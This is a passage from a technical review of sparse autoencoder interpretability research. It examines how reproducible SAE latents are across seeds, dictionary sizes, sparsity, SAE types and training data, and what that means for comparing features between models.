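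Latents that fire more often tend to be more reproducible, and dead latents are the extreme case of this pattern. In the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for matched latents that fired about once per million tokens and 0.96 for the most active ones. In GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same tendency, but a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents with counterparts in every SAE.

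A same-model baseline therefore depends on which latents it includes. Dropping rarely firing latents tends to raise the match rate in a cross-model study, so its baseline needs the same cut-off.

### Does a matched latent do the same thing?

The measures so far compare directions, while *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether matched latents have the same effect on the network. The experiments used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every sampled latent with its best one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

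To *ablate* a latent is to subtract what it adds to the activations and let the rest of the network run on the result. Let $\delta$ be the change in the encoder's output after ablating the first latent, and $\delta'$ the change after ablating its match. The pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \leq 0.25,$$

with both sums running over the same 500 images, none of which the SAEs had seen in training. In other words, the difference between the two changes must be no more than half the size of the first change.

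At layer 6 of DINOv2, 304 pairs (12%) passed. At layer 11 of SigLIP, 1,057 (41%) passed, and at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a half-sized dictionary, 1,790 (70%) passed. In one control, Li matched latents to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In another, Li shuffled the matches among latents of the trained SAEs, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. A third control used SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and it produced a single pass in two settings of 2,560 pairs each.

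The controls rule out the possibility that almost any pair would pass the output test, but the pass rate was not high. At layer 6 of DINOv2, only 512 of the 2,560 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, and 208 of those failed the test. No pair below the threshold passed in any of the three settings, so a cosine above 0.7 was necessary but not sufficient for two features to have the same effect.

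Some algebra shows why. Suppose two latents add $z\mathbf{v}$ and $z'\mathbf{v}'$ to each activation vector, with both directions of length 1. The same error, measured at the layer where the SAE reads the network, is

$$\frac{\sum \lVert z'\mathbf{v}' - z\mathbf{v} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z\mathbf{v} \rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. An error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't reach that, even if both latents fire on exactly the same inputs.

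This error at the SAE's own layer predicted the result of the full output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li introduced this measure after seeing the first results, but it predicted about as well on new images and on a second sample of latents. Latents matched at the usual threshold of 0.7 thus resemble each other, but many are too different to replace one another. A claim that two models use a feature in the same way needs a stricter criterion, and the same-model baseline under that criterion will be lower.

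The differences between settings fit the pattern in language models. Li had developed the test on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% when the dictionary had 3,072. The setting with the lowest pass rate also had the least sparse SAEs, with an average of 552 latents active per vector, compared with 76 in the setting with the highest pass rate. All of these SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which evidently doesn't guarantee a reproducible dictionary when the penalty leaves hundreds of latents active.

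### The published figures side by side

The table collects the main results. Unless the last column gives a plain decimal, the result is a share of latents or pairs.

| Study | Model and location | SAE type | Latents | Training tokens | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP 6 | TopK | 32,768 | 8B | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
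| EleutherAI | Pythia-160M, MLP 6 | TopK | 32,768 | 8B | Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 53% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | TopK | 131,000 | Not given | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 7 | TopK, $k = 64$ | 16,384 | 1B | Nearest decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | TopK, $k = 20$ | 16,384 | 500M | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
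| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream, layer 8 | ReLU | 16,384 | 500M | PW-MCC | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | TopK, $k = 80$ | 65,536 | 500M | PW-MCC | 0.79 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 16,384 or 65,536 | 50M against 500M | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines above 0.7 | 29% |
| Li | DINOv2, layer 6 | ReLU | 6,144 | 82M, with repeats | Same effect when ablated | 12% |
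| Li | DINOv2, layer 11 | ReLU | 3,072 | 82M, with repeats | Same effect when ablated | 70% |

No row can serve as a general baseline, because the choice of row could decide the conclusion. Two models with the hypothetical match rate of 40% would look almost as similar as the SAEs allow if the baseline were the 42% from Pythia-160M. With the 75% from GPT-2 as the baseline, nearly half of the expected matches would be missing, and the models would look quite different. With the 30% from Llama, they would seem to have more in common than one model has with itself.

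No row uses activation correlation either, although it is the usual measure for comparing features between models. Stability varies so much with depth and architecture that a cross-model study needs its own baseline for each model and layer it compares.

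## What if the dictionaries also differ in size, type or training data?

Training SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, so cross-model studies often use SAEs that other researchers have already released. Those SAEs tend to differ in more than the model they were trained on. Lan and colleagues, for instance, paired some dictionaries of unequal size. A difference in size, sparsity, SAE type or training text can reduce the number of matching features, even between two SAEs trained on the same model.

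### The arithmetic of unequal dictionaries

A one-to-one matching can't contain more pairs than the smaller dictionary has latents. If dictionary A has 32,768 latents and dictionary B has 65,536, then

$$\text{match rate from B} \;\leq\; \frac{32{,}768}{65{,}536} = 50\%.$$

At least half of B's latents therefore stay unmatched, even if both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model and every latent in A has a perfect match.

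Real dictionaries fall well short of that ceiling. Suppose 42% of A's latents have a partner in B. That makes about 13,760 pairs, which cover only 21% of B's latents. Comparing this 21% with an equal-size baseline of 42% would wrongly suggest that the models share half as much as expected. Dividing the number of pairs by the size of the smaller dictionary avoids this mistake, but it doesn't remove the other effects of size.

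The same problem affects other percentages. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests features for specialised functions and reports that a smaller share passed in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. The Llama SAE had 32,768 latents and the Gemma SAE had 16,384. The paper lists this difference as a possible cause, since a larger dictionary lowers the percentage even if the number of specialised features is the same, and may also spread one function over several latents.

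Nearest-neighbour matching has no such ceiling, but searching from small to large usually gives a high match rate. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that, in a transformer trained on molecules, over 80% of a smaller dictionary's features had a counterpart in a larger one at a cosine above 0.9, although one-to-one correspondence was lower. Searching from large to small raises the harder question of whether the extra latents represent anything that the smaller dictionary lacks.

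### Stitching a larger SAE into a smaller one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) answered this question by moving latents from one SAE to another. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, using 300 million tokens of the same web text for each.

Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum, a latent from a second SAE on the same layer can simply join it:

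$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{small}} + z_i\mathbf{v}_i.$$

Here $z_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the activation and decoder direction of a latent from the larger SAE. (The full method also blends the two decoder biases, which were nearly identical.) If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE was already reconstructing that part of the activation, so the stitched version adds it twice, and they call the latent a *reconstruction latent*.

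Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so they sorted latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's mean squared error is 2.70 when this latent is inactive and 3.29 when it is active, while the larger SAE's error rises only half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

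The other 879 latents did have a close neighbour. The smaller SAE has only 768 latents, so at least 111 of the 879 must share a nearest neighbour with another latent. One-to-one matching could not pair all of these latents with their nearest neighbours.

Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in. They linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents per token. By alternating additions and swaps, they went from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 in four stages. Reconstruction improved on average along the way, although most individual swaps made it slightly worse.

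When the two dictionaries were the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. When the second dictionary was half as large, the match rate was 57%. Both comparisons used the same language model, layer and training text, so a similar size mismatch in a cross-model study could lower the match rate by 37 points even without any difference between the models.

Leask and colleagues also used a different cosine similarity threshold, 0.4, to separate new latents from refined ones in two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Latents between 0.4 and 0.7 would therefore count as unmatched under the usual matching threshold of 0.7, even though the smaller SAE already captures much of what they represent.

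### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with a made-up network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination and need only one. The second dictionary contains no new information, but it is sparser, so training favours it when the SAE has enough latents.

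Composite latents are hard to match by direction. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and contribute equally, the "blue square" direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each, barely above the usual threshold. With four such components, the cosine with each is 0.5, so the latent has no match.

To test how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It expressed each of the 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's meta-latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with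 20% for guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent with its nearest ordinary latent, then retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse. So a small dictionary may represent Einstein through several general latents and have no single latent that matches an Einstein latent.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its components don't capture almost half of what distinguishes one latent from another. Leask and colleagues showed that many latents can be broken into smaller parts, but they did not show that a large dictionary is just a rearrangement of a small one.

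### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a feature that has one latent in a smaller dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents in which one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". If another SAE has a single latent for both cases, each of these two latents covers only some of the tokens that it covers.

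Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work out what an ideal split does to activation matching. Suppose that a latent splits into parts that fire on separate inputs, each as strongly as the original did there. The cosine between the activations of the original and those of part $i$ is then

$$\rho_i = \sqrt{m_i/m},$$

where $m$ is the original's mean squared activation and $m_i$ is the portion that falls to part $i$. For latents that rarely fire, this cosine is nearly the same as the correlation that cross-model studies use.

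When a feature splits evenly, each part scores 0.71 against the original in a two-way split and 0.58 in a three-way split. In an 80–20 split, the larger part scores 0.89 and the smaller 0.45. At a threshold of 0.7, the original has no match after the three-way split, even though the three parts together reproduce it exactly.

*Feature absorption* is less visible. A general latent stops firing on some inputs that contain its feature, and a more specific latent represents the feature there instead. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's cosine with the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of that direction. Removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply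 reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing only the part unrelated to "starts with S" had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent SAE recovered all of them. They then made a specific feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside a general one, present in 25%. The general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of both feature directions. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of two when both features are present. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general rule consistent with this result, which is that no feature in an optimal dictionary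 turns on only while another is active.

In the toy example, absorption weakens the matches between an SAE that has absorbed the feature and one that hasn't. Their general latents fire on 20% and 25% of inputs, respectively, which gives an activation cosine of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. Their specific latents always fire together but have a decoder cosine of only 0.71. The general latents' activation cosine would fall below 0.7 if specific latents absorbed slightly more than half of the general latent's mean squared activation.

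Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. Two SAEs with different sizes or sparsity levels will therefore tend to have different gaps in their general latents.

Matching latents to groups recovers some of this lost information. For SAEs on CLIP, a model that links images and text, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with human labels. Assigning each concept a group of latents instead of a single latent gave better scores for all four SAE types tested.

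Suvorikova and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of dictionaries. They weight each latent by its mean squared activation and use optimal transport to divide that weight among several partners. When a latent splits perfectly into parts, all its weight goes to those parts, so nothing appears to be missing. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same partners, and the shares are harder to interpret. Flexible matching can also raise the measured agreement between any two dictionaries, including two trained on the same model.

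### Do larger dictionaries converge?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that, under certain conditions, if a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, SAEs of increasing size recover a growing set of these features, starting with the most common. Latents in small SAEs should then persist in larger ones.

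They tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary at a threshold of 0.7. When latents were matched by activation correlation instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

These results are compatible with the 657 novel latents in GPT-2, because Peng and colleagues searched from small dictionaries to large ones. The two papers do disagree about which latents are composites. Leask and colleagues decompose latents from large dictionaries into those of smaller ones, while Peng and colleagues decompose latents from small dictionaries into those of larger ones. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a latent from an SAE with 4,096 latents responds to mathematical transforms, electrical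 transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE has separate latents for these.

Sparsity may explain part of the conflict. As Leask and colleagues' dictionaries grew 128-fold, the average number of active latents per token rose only from 35 to 44, so training still strongly favored packing several properties into one latent. Peng and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. They also found that a latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs used the same $k$ as the largest, so they suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

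The two studies used different kinds of model as well as different SAEs, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, a mismatch in sparsity can look like an effect of size.

### Sparsity and SAE type

A dictionary's sparsity also affects which inputs its latents fire on. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found that latents for a word's first letter were precise in the sparsest dictionaries but missed many words starting with that letter. In less sparse dictionaries, these latents caught more of those words but also fired on more words starting with other letters. A latent from a very sparse dictionary and one from a less sparse dictionary could therefore represent the same letter and still correlate poorly.

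SAE type matters partly for the same reason. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which JumpReLU and TopK latents split more often than ReLU latents, so a comparison between a ReLU and a TopK dictionary may pair whole features with fragments. Changing the type while holding sparsity fixed is also hard. Leask and colleagues point out that JumpReLU training offers no direct way to set the number of active latents, and that the SAEs in an earlier comparison of types had quite different sparsity levels.

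### Training data

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of text. Depending on the pair of mixtures, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. As a control, they repeated the comparison with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of those directions matched, and the median was 1%, so similarities between the mixtures don't fully explain the agreement between SAEs. We can't tell from these results how many matches were lost by changing the text, because two SAEs trained on the same mixture would also have some directions that don't match.

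The training text can change the same-model baseline. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed, and repeated this with different training texts. One text was the language model's own unprompted output. The other three in this comparison were instruction-and-answer datasets, which these Pythia models had not been tuned on. The table gives the share of latents with a one-to-one match at a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

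| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

Cho and colleagues argue that SAEs become less stable when their training text is unlike what the language model learned from. The FLAN results fit this, but SAEs trained on the model's own output were no more stable than those trained on ordinary web text. In each of five other models, agreement was highest for SAEs trained on either the Pile or FineWeb, both public datasets. These SAEs were trained on only about 100 million tokens, so some of the differences may reflect how quickly their dictionaries converge on each dataset.

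The gap between the two Pythia models is larger than any gap between texts. Their SAEs also differed in layer, $k$ and learning rate, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the language models.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that broad training data leads an SAE to use its limited latents for common patterns, and reports that SAEs trained on medical text learned more specific medical features than Gemma Scope did. If one model's SAE were trained on medical text and the other's on web pages, many medical latents could have no match in the other SAE, even if both models represented the same medical knowledge.

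Training sets with the same number of tokens can still differ in ways that affect the SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that selects activations far from those already chosen. With 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, selecting distant activations raised the average length of the training vectors by 29% over random sampling. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but their latents usually had better automatic explanations.

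Even the order of the training data affects which latents an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw their training data in a different order. The share of their latents that matched at a cosine of 0.9 fell to 30% by the end of training. For SAEs with different starting weights, overlap rose during training to about 20%. A shared starting point can therefore still inflate the match rate after 200 million activations, by an amount that depends on when training stops.

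The text used for matching is a separate choice. Dorrell found that SAEs satisfy his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, but increasingly fail them on data less similar to it. If the matching text resembles only one SAE's training data, the other's latents may fire less cleanly and correlate less well for that reason alone.

### Settings to equalise or test

The safest design is to train new SAEs with independent seeds on both models, using the same SAE type, dictionary size, sparsity, training text and number of tokens, and to match their latents on the same sample of text. If the models' activation vectors differ in length, "the same size" could mean the same number of latents or the same number of latents per dimension. One-to-one matching needs the same number of latents, because the ceiling depends on that number.

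With ready-made SAEs, researchers can reproduce the mismatch within one model instead. Suppose model A has a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents trained on the Pile, and model B has a JumpReLU SAE with 65,536 latents trained on FineWeb. Training a second SAE on model A with B's settings shows how well the two settings agree when the model is the same. If the two SAEs on model A have a match rate of 25% and the cross-model rate is 22%, the models account for little of the disagreement, even if 22% is far below a published baseline.

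The same test on model B is worth the extra effort, because the effect of a recipe depends on the model. Switching from self-generated text to FLAN reduced the number of matches by about a seventh in Pythia-1.4B and by more than half in Pythia-2.8B.

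## Why do SAEs trained on the same activations disagree?

Two SAEs with identical settings, trained on the same activations in the same order, still learn different dictionaries if their starting weights differ. This has four main candidate explanations. The runs may get stuck in different poor solutions, or training may stop before the dictionaries have settled. The SAEs may have too few latents to cover all the rare features, so each run learns a different subset. Or the activations may allow several equally good dictionaries, so even perfect training would not make two runs agree.

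Which explanation is right matters for comparisons between models. An unmatched latent represents something absent from the second SAE's dictionary if that SAE missed a rare feature, but not if the two SAEs only divided the same content differently.

### Four conditions for agreement

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. It compares an SAE trained on $N$ activations with another trained on a random fraction of them. The distance between their decoders is

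$$d_D = \min_{P}\ \lVert D - D'P \rVert_F,$$

where the columns of $D$ and $D'$ are the decoder directions, $P$ reorders them, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero only if both dictionaries contain the same directions. The theorem states that this distance, and the equivalent one for the encoders, shrinks to zero as $N$ grows if four assumptions hold:

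- Both runs have the same objective, including architecture, preprocessing and sparsity mechanism.
- With enough data, the average loss on the sample approaches the average loss on the whole distribution, for all parameter settings at once.
- Training gets close to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All solutions with the lowest loss on the whole distribution contain the same features, in some order, and any clearly different set of features has a clearly higher loss.

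Under the first three assumptions, both SAEs approach the lowest possible loss. Under the fourth, only one dictionary has that loss, so both SAEs approach that dictionary and therefore each other. The same reasoning applies to two SAEs trained with different seeds on equal amounts of data.

Two seeds satisfy the first assumption by design, and the second is reasonable for a large sample. Disagreement that persists after long training therefore suggests that the third or fourth assumption fails. The fourth, *identifiability*, means that the data determine a method's answer, apart from harmless changes such as the order of the latents. Ghosh and colleagues assume identifiability without proving it, so their theorem gives a condition to check but doesn't establish whether SAEs meet it.

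### Does training get stuck?

SAE training isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, because the loss is non-convex. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the best decoder is a convex problem if the encoder is fixed. Finding the best encoder for a fixed decoder is also convex, as long as each latent keeps firing for the same features. Training both together can still end in a poor solution.

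Their example has two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which occur one at a time, and two latents. One latent per feature would reconstruct them perfectly. Suppose instead that one latent fires with strength 1 for both features and adds $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, while the other never fires. The total squared error is 1. Changing only the decoder can't reduce it, because $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is the average of the two targets. Changing only the active latent's encoder can't either, because 1 is already the best strength for that direction. The other latent could reduce the error, but it receives no training signal because it never fires.

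Silent latents probably explain little of the disagreement in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains silent latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Their unstable latents do fire, though less often than stable ones.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested whether a better SAE design removes the disagreement. They generated 768-dimensional vectors from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions and changed a TopK SAE in three steps. They first allowed negative activations, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty for overlap between latents that are likely to fire together, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its estimate five times. They repeated the experiment on activations from Pythia-160M. The similarity columns give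 the PW-MCC between seeds.

| SAE design | Synthetic data: error | Synthetic data: similarity | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.166 | 0.81 |
| With negative activations | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.177 | 0.87 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.179 | 0.86 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 |

The synthetic data had a single correct dictionary, which the ordinary TopK SAE failed to recover but the full design recovered almost perfectly. Some of the improvement comes from how the data were made, since the synthetic features could have negative strengths, which a single TopK latent can't represent.

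On Pythia, the full design had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest similarity between runs. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation. But the experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from another, that Pythia's activations allow several good dictionaries. If they do, we would expect the same result, because a stronger encoder could improve reconstruction without making the runs agree.

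### Too little training, or too few latents?

Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, but in GPT-2 the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. Undertraining can't explain those latents unless agreement starts to improve again with much more training.

Rare features are a problem even with plenty of data, because they compete for a limited number of latents. Song and colleagues studied this with synthetic data containing 800 known features in ten equal clusters. The second cluster was half as common as the first, the third was a third as common, and so on, roughly as word frequencies fall off in natural language. They trained an SAE with only 80 latents and found that the number assigned to cluster $i$ was approximately

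$$D_i \approx 80 \cdot \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34,$$

where $p_i$ is the cluster's probability. Because $\beta$ is above 1, common clusters get more than their proportional share. By this formula, the most common cluster gets about 36 latents for its 80 features, while the rarest, which is a tenth as common, gets fewer than two. Different runs can easily spend those two latents on different features. In a larger version with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, matched latents were more similar across seeds the more often they fired.

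Having too many latents also reduces agreement. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the average similarity to the true dictionary was 0.95, but the similarity between seeds was only 0.77. Several latents closely matched the same feature, and the extra ones differed from run to run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity was 0.75 to the true dictionary and 0.60 between seeds.

Rarity can't fully explain why real SAEs disagree, because some unmatched latents fire more often than latents found in every run. A shortage of latents doesn't seem to be the main cause either. If it were, larger dictionaries should agree more, but at one layer of Pythia-160M the share of unstable latents rose sharply with dictionary size.

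### When do activations determine a single dictionary?

Without a sparsity requirement, they never do. If $\mathbf{h} = D\mathbf{z}$, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\mathbf{h} = (DR)(R^{-1}\mathbf{z}),$$

so $DR$ is an equally accurate dictionary. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because $R^{-1}\mathbf{z}$ usually has many more non-zero entries than $\mathbf{z}$. But *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that even with noiseless data, researchers can recover the true dictionary only under strong assumptions about its structure.

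The theory that Song and colleagues adapt to SAEs relies on the *spark condition*. A dictionary $A$ satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents give the same reconstruction. Equivalently, any $2k$ of its directions must be linearly independent. If some nontrivial combination of $2k$ directions summed to zero, moving half of the terms to the other side would give two different codes for the same vector, each with at most $k$ active latents.

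The spark condition makes the code unique once the dictionary is known. A further theorem covers the dictionary itself. For each sparsity level, there is a set of

$$n = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

sparse codes that is rich enough to settle the matter. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both reconstruct the data from these codes perfectly with $k$ active latents, they must be identical up to the order and scale of their directions.

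For a TopK SAE, Song and colleagues give three sufficient conditions:

- Exactly $k$ latents are active on each input.
- Reconstruction error is close to zero on data that include the required set of codes.
- Decoding any $k$-latent code and encoding the result returns the original code.

They prove that the last condition implies the spark condition, since an encoder can't return two different codes for one vector.

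Only the first condition holds by design, although real activations need not contain the same number of features on every token. The error condition fails, since the GPT-2 TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. The formula for the required number of codes gives more than $10^{133}$ for an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$, while Song and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens. That many codes would be sufficient but aren't necessary. In a small synthetic test with 16 features and $k = 3$, the formula gives 940,800 codes, yet TopK SAEs trained on 50,000 samples reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true dictionary. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible but doesn't guarantee one for SAEs of realistic size, and Song and colleagues don't claim that it does.

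Nelson and colleagues prove a result that holds despite small errors. It requires the combined set of latents active on any two inputs to be nearly perpendicular, and the latents to occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The second requirement fails if one latent fires only when another does. For example, in a dictionary without feature absorption, a latent for "short" would fire only when the latent for words starting with S does.

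They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder, there is another that reconstructs the data equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia show this pattern. After matching, the average similarity between directions was 0.81, but the latents active in both SAEs on an input made up only 40% of those active in either, or about 23 of the 40 active in each SAE. Replacing the encoder with a standard sparse-coding algorithm lowered the share from 40% to 35%, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Researchers who match latents by activation need a baseline that includes this extra source of disagreement.

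The sparsity mechanism can also affect how many solutions are equally good. Tang and colleagues show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. They analyze only reconstruction error, which does not penalize spreading a feature over several latents. An L1 penalty discourages this because several directions that sum to a given vector need at least as much total activation as one direction aligned with it. This may be one reason ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs in GPT-2.

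### One plane, two sets of axes

Suppose part of each activation lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in all directions. One SAE might cover the plane with latents pointing north, east, south and west, and another with latents pointing northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. The first SAE reconstructs a point one unit to the north with one latent, while the second uses two, each with a strength of about 0.71. The reverse is true for a point one unit to the northeast. Averaged over the plane, both SAEs reconstruct equally well with equally sparse codes, so the loss does not favour either.

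Each latent in this example has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, just enough to pass the usual threshold. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can be arranged so that no cosine between them exceeds 0.5. The match rate is then zero, even though the two dictionaries cover the same space. Matching by activation would not help either, because for points spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between the closest latents is at most about 0.61.

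Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. When they trained TopK SAEs with different seeds, the generic features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions, while the planar features reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

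As a group, the latents for the planar features were much more reproducible. The subspace they occupied was clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same contrast when they changed the sparsity or the number of dimensions the 20 features shared.

The difficulty arises because these 20 features violate the spark condition if two can be active together, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. If the eight features are drawn at random without repeats, about half of the activations contain at least two of these planar features. The SAE receives only their sum, which other pairs of directions could also produce.

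Rotated axes probably don't fully explain the disagreement, even here. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent that lies in the plane goes unmatched only if the other SAE has no latent within about 46 degrees of it. Twenty latents spread around the plane would rarely leave a gap that large. So either many of the learned latents point partly out of the plane, or the SAEs used far fewer than 20 latents to cover it.

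The planar features were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted what the other latents explained, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were substantially closer to the true features than the SAE's latents were. This method is impractical for training because it requires knowing the number of hidden features, and retraining the encoder around the new directions did not improve reconstruction. But it shows that activations can contain information about individual features that a standard SAE fails to separate.

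### Evidence from real SAEs

If the same mechanism operates in language models, unstable latents should share a limited region of activation space, and that region should be similar across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for both patterns in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs.

They measured the size of the region by *effective rank*, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills evenly:

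$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

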